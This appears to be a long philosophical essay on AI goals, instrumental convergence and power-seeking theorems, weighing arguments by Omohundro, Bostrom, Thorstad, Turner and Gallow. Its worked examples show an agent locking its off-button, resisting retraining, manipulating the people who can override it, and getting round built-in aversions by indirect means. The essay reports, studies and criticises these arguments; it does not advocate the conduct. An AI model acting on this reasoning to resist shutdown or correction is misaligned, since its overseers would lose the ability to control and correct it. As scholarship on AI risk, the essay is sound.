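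His first reason is that an agent has to interpret its goal using what it knows. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, a machine that has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, has to decide whether the bits of bent wire it makes are still paperclips. If it decided they were not, it would stop well before converting the universe. Precise technical terms would not remove the problem. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a fraction of a second, so even a length in metres depends on a theory of light. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a substance called phlogiston escaped from burning things. If one of them had left instructions to remove all the phlogiston from a room, a modern assistant would have to either give up or guess what the chemist would have wanted if he had known better.

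This is a good argument that a mind's behaviour can change even if the wording of its goal stays the same. It doesn't show how far the behaviour would drift, and Totschnig admits that his judgement about that is speculative.

Totschnig considers his second reason "incontrovertible". He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if it serves some value, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will. Totschnig argues that, on any of these views, we should expect the machine to change its original goal once it found values in the relevant source.

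The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a mind that understands goals will care whether its own goal is justified. An anthropologist can know exactly why a ritual binds the people she studies without feeling bound by it. Likewise, a machine could know that humans expect goals to be justified and still keep making paperclips without a justification. It would drop an unjustified goal only if it were already disposed to do so. Even then, its justifications would have to end at some value it didn't justify further, and that value would serve as its final goal.

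Greater intelligence probably lets a mind consider other goals, and perhaps gives it the technical skill to rewrite its own, but that doesn't mean it will want to use these abilities. Totschnig thinks his opponents wrongly model future AI on today's machines. In a comment on his paper, the ethicist Pär Segerdahl (2022) suspects that everyone in the discussion assumes we should project an image of ourselves onto future AI, and that they disagree only about which image is right. He asks whether trying to do so is meaningful at all.

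Totschnig says the good news is that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, and the bad news is that we cannot hope for a superintelligent genie under our control. I think only the bad news follows from the argument. If nobody can predict what a machine will come to value, nobody can rule out that it will value making paperclips, particularly if values come from an individual's will.

A machine that revised its own goals would be less predictable, because it could become either more or less inclined to seek autonomy. It might begin by wanting freedom and later lose interest in it. Another machine might begin by wanting to follow its makers' legitimate instructions. After studying law and politics, it might decide that hardly any of their instructions were legitimate and lock them out, while still describing its goal in the same words.

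### Learning facts and values together

Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems whatever goal it was trained towards. Game-playing systems suggest that goals and skill are independent. Programmers can train them on almost any scoring rule, and a system with a badly written rule may become very good at something pointless, such as moving in circles to collect points. But playing a video game is a narrow skill. If broader skills could be learned only along with particular values, intelligence would constrain goals.

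Heylighen thinks that language models absorb people's values along with their knowledge. He thinks that facts and values are also inseparable in animals' perception. For example, a bitter taste is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. On his view, values direct a mind's attention to what is relevant, and forcing a language model to pursue a single goal would make it less intelligent.

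Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) partly tested this in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They made four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and another four that mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a nurse's $25 or $7,500 watch. Then they asked dozens of language models to rate the sentences for morality, grammar or the object's economic value.

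Ratings of morality and grammar should be unrelated, since bad people can speak good English. Among human raters, the correlation between the two was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, it was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Its price ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with morality and only about 0.3 with real prices. Morality influenced these other ratings, but grammar and price hardly affected the model's moral ratings, which agreed closely with people's.

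This fits part of Heylighen's account. The price of a watch is a matter of fact, but a moral evaluation influenced this model's estimate of it. Cho and colleagues found similar overlap inside models that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the models had probably picked it up from human writing.

Other results count against him. The large closed models in the study did not mix up the ratings in this way, though some smaller commercial models did for prices. The number of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, had almost no relationship with how much a model mixed them up. The mixing also made price and grammar ratings less accurate. When the researchers reversed the internal activity of Qwen2.5 7B along a direction that corresponded to morality, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55,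 depending on where in the network they intervened, and its grammar ratings improved too. The same kind of intervention lowered the agreement between its moral judgements and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. They got similar results with two other small models. If values made a model's knowledge usable, we would expect interfering with them to make its other judgements worse.

Heylighen could fairly reply that rating single sentences is nothing like deciding what matters in an open-ended problem. The study also measured judgements rather than motives, and a model can give a kidney donor nine out of ten without being inclined to be generous. The results are therefore evidence against his general claim that intelligence needs knowledge and values to be inseparable, but they don't show whether a language model's goals can vary freely.

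If Heylighen is right, language models will mostly have conventional values. He expects them to be submissive, and worries more that they will flatter people who hold unhealthy beliefs than that they will rebel. But he writes that a model is not guaranteed to always make the morally preferable choice. And if a model can't learn what people know without absorbing what they value, developers who want an obedient model can't simply leave out the human love of freedom.

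### Competition between minds

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, the ones that last will tend to have goals that increase their own intelligence and keep their options open. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not make a mind moral.

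According to this argument, a very capable agent's picture of the world would keep changing. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would repeatedly have to work out what counted as a paperclip. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, and both tasks would use up resources. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake could use the same resources to become more capable instead, and it would win if the competition lasted long enough.

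The standard reply is that the paperclip maximiser could behave just like its rival for as long as necessary and make paperclips later. The essay accepts that the maximiser could pursue science and computing power in the meantime, but doubts that its motives would survive so much reflection and so many surprises.

The strength of the argument depends on how much keeping an odd goal slows an AI's growth, which the essay does not estimate. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and the one that values intelligence grows by 10% a year. If the other's goal slows its growth to 9%, then after 500 years the first will have about 96 times as much. If the other grows by 9.99%, the first will have less than 5% more. A goal that takes up one line of notes might have almost no effect on growth.

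The competition might also end early if an AI with a silly goal gained a decisive advantage and suppressed all its rivals for good. The essay treats this as the strongest objection. It answers that staying in power would be hard, because the AI would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But the AI could remain intelligent in order to do these things without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

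Competition may not favour intelligence either. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants do extremely well by being suited to their surroundings. Simple programs that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might likewise outcompete very intelligent ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is plausible for ants, but people have struggled to get rid of bacteria and computer viruses.

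The essay lists findings that would count against its argument, such as capable models that keep the exact goals they were trained on while their understanding of the world changes radically. We don't yet have evidence either way for systems that improve themselves over long periods.

Of all these objections, this one would most undermine hopes of obedience. Being switched off removes every option an agent has, and being corrected may remove some of them, so a mind that valued its options for their own sake would always have a reason to prevent both. People could counter this by selecting for docility, but only while they controlled the selection, and the essay is about what happens when agents compete and modify themselves.

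### Where goals might settle

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a mind's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it can end only at the goal that morality prescribes. The number of possible end points could also fall between these extremes, with a mind's starting goal determining which one it reaches.

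Showing that greater intelligence leads minds to only a few sets of goals could refute the orthogonality thesis, but it wouldn't guarantee obedience. For that, every one of those sets would have to include accepting direction from the mind's creators. Morality doesn't clearly include this, goals a mind chooses for itself may not, and a preference for keeping options open mostly excludes it.

A guarantee would also have to hold while a mind was still becoming more intelligent. Suppose every mind eventually came to accept direction, but only once it was far more intelligent than any human. Before reaching that point, a system might already be able to disable its off switch, and might have a goal that gave it a reason to do so. Its makers would have to keep control of it until it no longer wanted to escape.

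## Why an agent that does not want freedom may still resist control

An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if its goal has nothing to do with freedom. A robot that cares only about chess can't play once somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if its programmers gave it no wish to survive. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used this example to argue that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. He calls self-protection a drive and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". By this definition, a chess robot will let people unplug it only if somebody designs it to.

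In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) applies the argument to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks or hand-written rules. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues more briefly that a robot cannot play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He says his nine-year-old nephew can explain this, although very smart people still dispute it. Some of them object to steps that this short version omits.

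Bostrom called the general claim instrumental convergence. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so he concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes better technology and more resources, but staying in operation and keeping the same final goals are the most relevant to autonomy, because people control a system mainly by stopping it or changing its goals.

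### The off-button

Suppose a museum uses an AI agent to catalogue its photographs overnight. The agent's utility function gives 10 to the result if the agent keeps running and 4 if the staff stop it partway. The agent expects a 50% chance that they will stop it if it leaves the off-button alone. It could also lock the button, so that the staff would have to find the right cable and pull it out, which would reduce the chance to 10%. The expected values are:

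- leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- locking it: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

The agent gains 2.4 by locking the button, so it will do so if it loses less than 2.4, in the same units, in the process. The loss might be time it could have spent on the photographs. The calculation includes no value for freedom or survival.

The gain is the value lost in a shutdown (10 − 4 = 6) multiplied by the reduction in the chance of a shutdown (0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4). If the agent could reduce the chance only from 5% to 1%, it would gain 0.04 × 6 = 0.24, which might not be worth the effort. If a second agent would take over and finish the catalogue equally well, the gain would be zero because no value would be lost in a shutdown.

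Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with almost any settled goal would benefit from a lower chance of being overridden, because it can expect to achieve less of its goal if people might override it. What the agent does depends on the drawbacks of each option. It might remove the people who can override it, influence them, make itself indispensable, or comply because the drawbacks of everything else are too great. If no available action is worth its drawbacks, Clark says the agent has a regret rather than an incentive.

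Clark also applies the argument to kind goals. An agent that wants people to flourish cannot achieve this by killing them, but it could still manipulate the few who can switch it off. Suppose it serves a million equally happy people, ten of whom can override it, and it measures success by adding up everyone's welfare. If manipulating those ten destroyed all their welfare and affected nobody else's, the total would fall by 10/1,000,000, or 0.001%. The agent would accept that loss for any larger gain elsewhere. This assumes that the agent does not value oversight as a way to catch its own mistakes, and that it objects to manipulation only because of the lost welfare. Many people would not consider such a goal kind, but a programmer trying to specify a kind goal might well produce it.

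### Keeping the same goals

The museum could also leave the agent running and give it a different job. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. By the agent's original standard, this is worse than being shut down, because it would work against what it used to want. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. This reason doesn't extend to instrumental goals, so an agent that learns of a better way to catalogue photographs should drop the old way.

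Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping the same goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Survival seems more fundamental for people because it is usually one of our final goals. A program can make exact duplicates of itself. If the museum's agent has a duplicate on another server, it loses little when the staff delete one copy, because the other will finish the catalogue. But if they retrain both to write publicity, neither will finish it. Bostrom adds that advanced programs might exchange memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or personalities.

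An agent like this might accept the shutdown of a particular machine but resist an update, so a successful test of the off switch would be poor evidence that its makers could correct it. And if the staff found a fault and decided to stop every copy, the agent would have the same reason to prevent this as an agent with no copies.

Some agents would have reasons to change their own goals. The previous sections described a paperclip maximiser that did so to avoid a shutdown. Bostrom also mentions agents that want to become more compassionate, and agents that delete part of a utility function because storing it uses more resources than it is worth. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a less reassuring case, in which an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its rivals see it, so that they would be afraid to attack. In most of these cases, the agent changes its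 goal to serve one it already has, which is different from accepting whatever goal its creators choose.

### Useful is not the same as worth doing

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

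The same can be true of the museum's agent. If its utility function counted obstructing the staff as a loss of 3, locking the button would be worth 9.4 − 3 = 6.4, and the agent would leave the button alone even though locking it would still help with the catalogue.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and still question whether the agent's scruple is large enough. A scruple worth 2 would reduce the value of locking the button to 7.4, which is still more than the 7 for leaving it unlocked. A scruple worth 3 would be enough here, but not on a more valuable job. If the outcomes were worth 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4, the agent would gain 24 by locking the button. Thorstad calls an extreme form of this problem rapid swamping, in which an agent values some goal so much that achievable progress towards it outweighs the harm of taking power from humanity.

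Thorstad doubts that developers will build such agents. He accepts that training can give a system slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, and that simple systems have gone further wrong. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves and collected them instead of opening chests when keys were plentiful. But Thorstad expects such errors to shrink as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

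The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined an AI that tries to cure cancer as fast as possible by giving every living person tumours for use in medical trials. Thorstad's evidence includes a short test in which he gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave moral reasons.

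This shows that a language model can recognise limits that are not stated in its instructions. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a mind could answer moral questions well without caring about the answers. How a model behaves when someone is about to stop it before it finishes a job would be better evidence than its reply to an imaginary case.

Thorstad is also arguing mainly against something more extreme than autonomy-seeking, the claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent would need to have almost no scruples to do that. It could have far more scruples and still lock a button for one night. Many people who would never rob a bank will drive at 35 in a 30 zone when they are late. His objection is therefore strong against predictions of catastrophe, but it does not rule out small acts of resistance.

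### What it means to promote a goal

Another objection concerns the word "promote". Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* reconstructs Bostrom's argument about resources. The first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence could have. It follows that a superintelligence would have a reason to acquire such amounts, almost whatever it wanted.

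Sharadin accepts the first premise. For example, a man who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up his umbrella, unless it is full of holes. The second premise depends on what it means to promote a goal, which philosophers disagree about. On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely. On fit-based accounts, it does so, roughly, by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the premise, so the argument gives us no reason to be scared unless someone has a better account.

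A probabilistic account needs to specify the alternative against which an action makes an outcome "more likely". In the museum, locking the button raises the agent's chance of running to the end from 50% to 90%, compared with leaving the button alone. But if the agent could ask the staff to let it finish, and they would agree nine times out of ten, locking the button would give it no better chance than asking.

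One reply is that an agent that maximises expected value doesn't need a theory of promotion. It calculates that leaving the button alone is worth 7, and that locking it and asking are each worth 9.4 before subtracting any drawbacks, and then picks whichever option is best after subtracting them. This rescues the example, but it means that the original claim, that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to resist, isn't enough to predict resistance. An agent can have some reason to resist and a better reason to ask, so the prediction also requires that resistance beat all its other options.

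Sharadin's argument is about extreme resources, although he says it can be adapted to extreme power or influence. A locked button is not extreme in any of these ways. He also doesn't claim that a single exception would refute Bostrom, who made his claim only about a wide range of goals and situations.

He also points out that philosophers have used the same style of reasoning to reach optimistic conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, everybody will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, so everybody has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. An AI that relied on people for electricity and repairs would have a similar reason to cooperate. Bostrom accepts that cooperation could be an agent's best policy in some situations, but he warns against relying on this. An agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would cooperate with people only until it expected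 to get more digits by turning on them.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can drop a goal and still be instrumentally rational in this sense.

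Suppose a woman intends to water her neighbour's plants on Friday. On Thursday she takes a pill that removes the goal, and on Friday she stays at home while the plants dry out. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because the watering isn't due until Friday, and by then she no longer has the goal. We might still criticise her for giving up a worthwhile goal, but that would be about her *ends-rationality*, meaning how well she chooses her goals. The argument for instrumental convergence relies only on *means-rationality*, meaning how well an agent pursues the goals it has.

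The natural reply is that she made a mistake on Thursday. She still wanted the plants to have water on Friday and knew the pill would prevent it, so taking it was like throwing away the watering can. Southan and colleagues think losing a goal is different from losing the means to achieve it, because once the goal is gone, she can no longer fail at it.

Who is right seems to depend on what she wanted. The pill defeats her goal if she wanted the plants to be alive next week, whatever she wants by then, but not if she wanted only to act well on whatever goals she had at the time. The difference is easier to see in an artificial agent. Suppose an agent would make 10 paperclips a day for two days, but its operators propose to rewrite it overnight so that it makes 10 cakes on the second day instead.

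| How the agent scores the future | Keeps its goal | Accepts the rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the goal it has now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| By whatever goal it has on each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to resist having that goal rewritten. An agent that judges each day by whatever goal it has that day is indifferent to such a change, but this doesn't solve the problem of control, because the agent would also rewrite its own goal if it could. A goal that gave it 1,000 points for sitting still would be much more attractive than making paperclips or cakes, so its operators would have trouble keeping it at work.

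The timing problem is a good objection to the claim that rationality alone requires every agent to preserve its goals, but it gives little reason to expect agents to abandon them. An agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires even if those desires are randomly selected. The timing problem also doesn't affect the off-button calculation, because the museum's agent has the same goal throughout.

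### When the argument applies

An agent that does not want freedom has a reason to resist control only if its goal depends on what happens later. A system that cares only about its answer to the current question loses nothing if people switch it off afterwards. But even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to resist. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them to be more certain that there were 32, if it had nothing better to do. He uses the example to explain why such an agent might acquire unlimited resources, but the agent would also have a small reason to stay switched on.

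The agent must also expect interference and expect it to harm its goal. In the museum example, the staff were as likely to stop a good run as a bad one. Suppose instead that they press the button only when the agent is about to ruin the catalogue. This happens half the time, and a ruined catalogue is worth 0. Leaving the button alone is still worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If the agent locks it now, there is a 50% chance of a good run, a 40% chance that it ruins the catalogue and a 10% chance that the staff stop it in time. Locking the button is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4. An agent that understood this would leave the button alone for the sake of the catalogue. Clark's argument does not apply to such agents, because it covers only those that see no corrective value in an override.

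An agent has reason to resist only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks, including the risk of failure and punishment. If there were an even chance that the staff would discover the lock and delete the whole catalogue, locking the button would be worth about half of 9.4, or 4.7, and the agent would do better to leave it alone. But drawbacks that deter one agent may not deter a more capable one. Omohundro expects an intelligent system to treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. If designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another program to run the changed version. Likewise, an agent with a revulsion against touching the off-button might hire an electrician to disconnect it. Bostrom adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice such opportunities.

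Finally, the agent must have no other goal that outweighs the gain. To prevent resistance reliably, such a goal would have to do so even when the job was very valuable, and it would have to forbid the specific act of resistance. A rule against hurting people would not stop the museum's agent from locking a button. An agent might also lack the preferences that the calculation requires. Omohundro thinks that powerful systems will tend to remove inconsistencies in what they want. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. Bostrom sees no strong general reason for agents to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs, because an inconsistency may do little harm and take a lot of effort to fix. Clark's argument requires an agent that can rank every pair of options, and he notes that a proposal by the philosopher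 Elliott Thornley avoids the argument by designing agents that cannot do this.

Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive is not enough to predict behaviour without knowing its size. Someone who knew only that the museum's agent wanted to finish the catalogue could not say whether it would lock the button. Theorems about what most possible goals would favour can make Bostrom's "wide range" more precise, but they cannot show how much this agent would lose by locking the button or how strong its scruples are.

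## What the mathematics says about most possible goals

Bostrom claimed that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to protect itself. He did not explain how to count goals, which makes the claim hard to prove or refute. Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to make it precise. They describe an ideal agent, leave its goals open and work out which choices would best serve most possible goals. They disagree about whether most goals would lead the agent to try to survive, mainly because they make different assumptions about what it can care about and what it would face if it survived.

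### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP is like a one-player board game with a finite number of positions, called states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one.

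A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The *discount rate*, written γ, sets how much later rewards matter. If γ is 0.5, each step of waiting halves a reward's value, and if γ is close to 1, each step reduces it only slightly. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state. It is optimal if no other policy would earn more discounted reward.

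Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards to compare what agents with different goals would do in it. In their model, shutdown is a *terminal state*, which means that no action leads out of it.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could earn starting from s, and the average is over all the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction converts a total into a reward per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

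Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward forever, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average rises to 3/4.

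### One way to stop and three ways to carry on

In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or enter the first of three rooms. Once inside, it can move between the rooms or stay in any of them for ever. It therefore has four possible resting states, which are shutdown and the three rooms. Their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

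A very patient agent cares only about where it finally settles. Shutdown is one of the four resting states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so carrying on is best with probability 3/4.

This agent is equally likely to prefer shutdown or any single room, so it has no particular dislike of shutdown. It usually carries on because doing so lets it choose the best of three rooms. Patience also matters, because an agent that cared only about its next state would compare shutdown with the first room alone and would choose shutdown half the time.

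Turner and colleagues' theorems define "most" by rearranging rewards among the states, and they do not depend on a particular distribution of rewards. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 6, 4 and 1 to the four resting states. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and carrying on is better in the other 18. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements support it as contradict it.

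Their theorem about keeping options open compares two actions. Suppose everything the agent could do after the first matches part of what it could do after the second, once we relabel the states. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these actions. Then, at any discount rate, the second action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the first. In the example, swapping the labels of shutdown and the first room turns "shut down for ever" into "stay in the first room for ever", which is one of the agent's options if it carries on.

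That kind of exact match is rare, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For these agents, only the places where they could end up have to match, not the routes they take. So they tend not to end up in any given resting state if they could reach others.

This is true of a spot on the floor as well as of shutdown. A robot with an unknown goal probably won't stay forever in the exact centre of a room, though it may well cross the centre on its way somewhere else. It can't go anywhere after being shut down, so it will tend to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues give the example of a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means immediate death and other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, even though most of them are nothing like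 the game's own scoring.

Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But in the model, the agent itself chooses whether to enter the shutdown state, and there are no people, off-button or permission. If the museum's staff gave their cataloguing agent the same choice and it kept running, it would be using the operational autonomy they had given it without seeking more.

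The model also leaves out the reward lost by resisting, which could have deterred the museum's agent from locking its off-button. An agent that maximises average reward over an endless future ignores any temporary loss, because a finite loss spread over infinitely many steps averages to zero. Real agents with deadlines would give such losses more weight.

Even within the model, the action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. A railway can produce the same figures. Suppose a hub station has trains to three towns, and a smaller station has faster trains to two of them. The hub offers more choice, but a traveller whose favourite town is equally likely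 to be any of the three will do better through the smaller station two times out of three.

### Dreamland

Thorstad accepts the theorems but doubts that they identify a lasting threat. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has six states and the agent can stay in any of them. There are now nine resting states, six in Dreamland and three in the rooms. If their rewards are again independent draws from one distribution, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 6/9. An agent that would have chosen shutdown only a quarter of the time now chooses something equally harmless two-thirds of the time. With 600 dream states, the probability would be 600/603, or more than 99%.

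Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could remove the threat by telling their agents about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that counting sheep is much the same as counting goats, and value all the dream states about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown also relied on that number.

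Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second answer, which changes the probabilities. If the agent gives all six dream states the same value, that value is one draw against three for the rooms, and the probability of entering Dreamland falls back to 1/4. If the agent also regards the three rooms as equivalent, the probability rises to 1/2. The building is the same in each case, and the three probabilities (2/3, 1/4 and 1/2) come from different assumptions about which differences matter to the agent.

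A defender of the theorems could reply that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others. An agent that is running can bring about many outcomes that really differ, such as a factory making cars or making medicine, whereas Dreamland contains six versions of one thing. This reply is reasonable and makes the basic result about shutdown more plausible. However, it relies on a view about which differences the agent is likely to care about, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

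Dreamland also shows that what matters is how many choices the agent has, which may differ from how many things could happen. After the museum's agent stops, the staff might finish the catalogue, abandon it or sell the building. These possibilities give the agent no extra reason to accept shutdown, because it can't choose among them.

### Rearranging an agent's values

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can't tell what it will do by counting rearrangements of those values. Suppose developers have trained an agent that gives shutdown a value of 9 and the three rooms 6, 4 and 1. It will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its values would make it carry on.

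The rearrangements would be relevant if the agent could easily have had one of them instead of its actual values. Thorstad doubts that it could, using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of rearrangements that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

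This is a good objection to using the theorems to predict how a particular trained agent will behave. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, acknowledging in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of the rearrangements than others. When training goes wrong, it usually doesn't shuffle values at random. For example, the system that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests had come to value something closely connected with its intended goal.

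Thorstad also complains that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown rather than disempowering humanity, but that matters less for autonomy-seeking.

Turner himself has become critical of this work. In 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. He objects that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning, training in which a system learns from rewards.

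He regards a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), as more realistic. Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents may fall far short of the maximum reward. They consider ways of making decisions that range from optimal to random, and find that many are *retargetable*, which roughly means that someone could redirect the process towards a different result by changing its settings. They argue that retargetable training could eventually produce agents that seek power over people. Their argument doesn't assume that agents choose optimally, but we would still need to know which settings developers are likely to choose.

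### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents her desires by giving a number to each way the world might turn out, and he treats these numbers as random. He assumes that her expected satisfaction is the same for every world, that her actual satisfaction is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and that learning how much she likes some worlds doesn't change what we should expect about the others.

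Gallow also lets the description of a world include what Sia did to bring it about, so she might prefer to receive a prize without having pressed a button for it. He thinks this is more realistic than assuming she cares only about the prize.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If her only options were to lock an off-button or leave it alone, she would lock it with probability 50%. In a single decision with n options, she chooses each option with probability at least 1/2^(n−1). With four options, for example, each has a probability of at least 1/8.

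Biases can appear when there are more than two options or when one choice leads to another. Gallow finds three of them.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. To show this, he assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose Sia can choose an act that is certain to bring about one particular world, or either of two acts that might each lead to any of thousands of worlds. Good and bad worlds nearly cancel out in the uncertain acts, so both have an expected value close to the average. The certain act is above average half the time, and is then the best of the three. The probability that Sia chooses it is therefore about 1/2, compared with about 1/4 for each of the others. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst, but this doesn't affect the probabilities because Sia always chooses the best act.

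This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. If Sia is new to the world and very disruptive, keeping her running may make the future harder to predict than switching her off would.

Gallow's second bias is towards keeping the same desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and could first change her desires so that she was sure to choose a. If she changes them, she gets a with new desires. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of a and b she prefers, with her old desires. If the values she assigns to these three possible outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best outcome is one where she keeps her desires. Gallow notes that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut her down to change what she wants.

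The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will take the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others. The probability of that is 1/5 if the values of the five prizes are independent draws from one distribution. Gallow finds this bias both in an agent that picks a whole plan and sticks to it and in one that predicts its own later choices, though for different reasons.

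The arithmetic is the same as in the three-room example, so Gallow would agree that Sia will probably carry on there. He denies that this amounts to a general bias towards survival, and uses Russian roulette to show why. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a 1 in 6 chance of killing her. If she lives, she faces the same choice again.

Suppose she can pull the trigger at most five times. She then has six plans, because she can stop after any number of pulls from zero to five. Only one plan avoids pulling the trigger at all, so if she is equally likely to choose any of them, there is a 5/6 chance that she will pull it at least once. A plan to pull it five times gives her about a 40% chance of surviving, or (5/6)^5. A bias towards acts that might lead to further choices can therefore make her risk her life.

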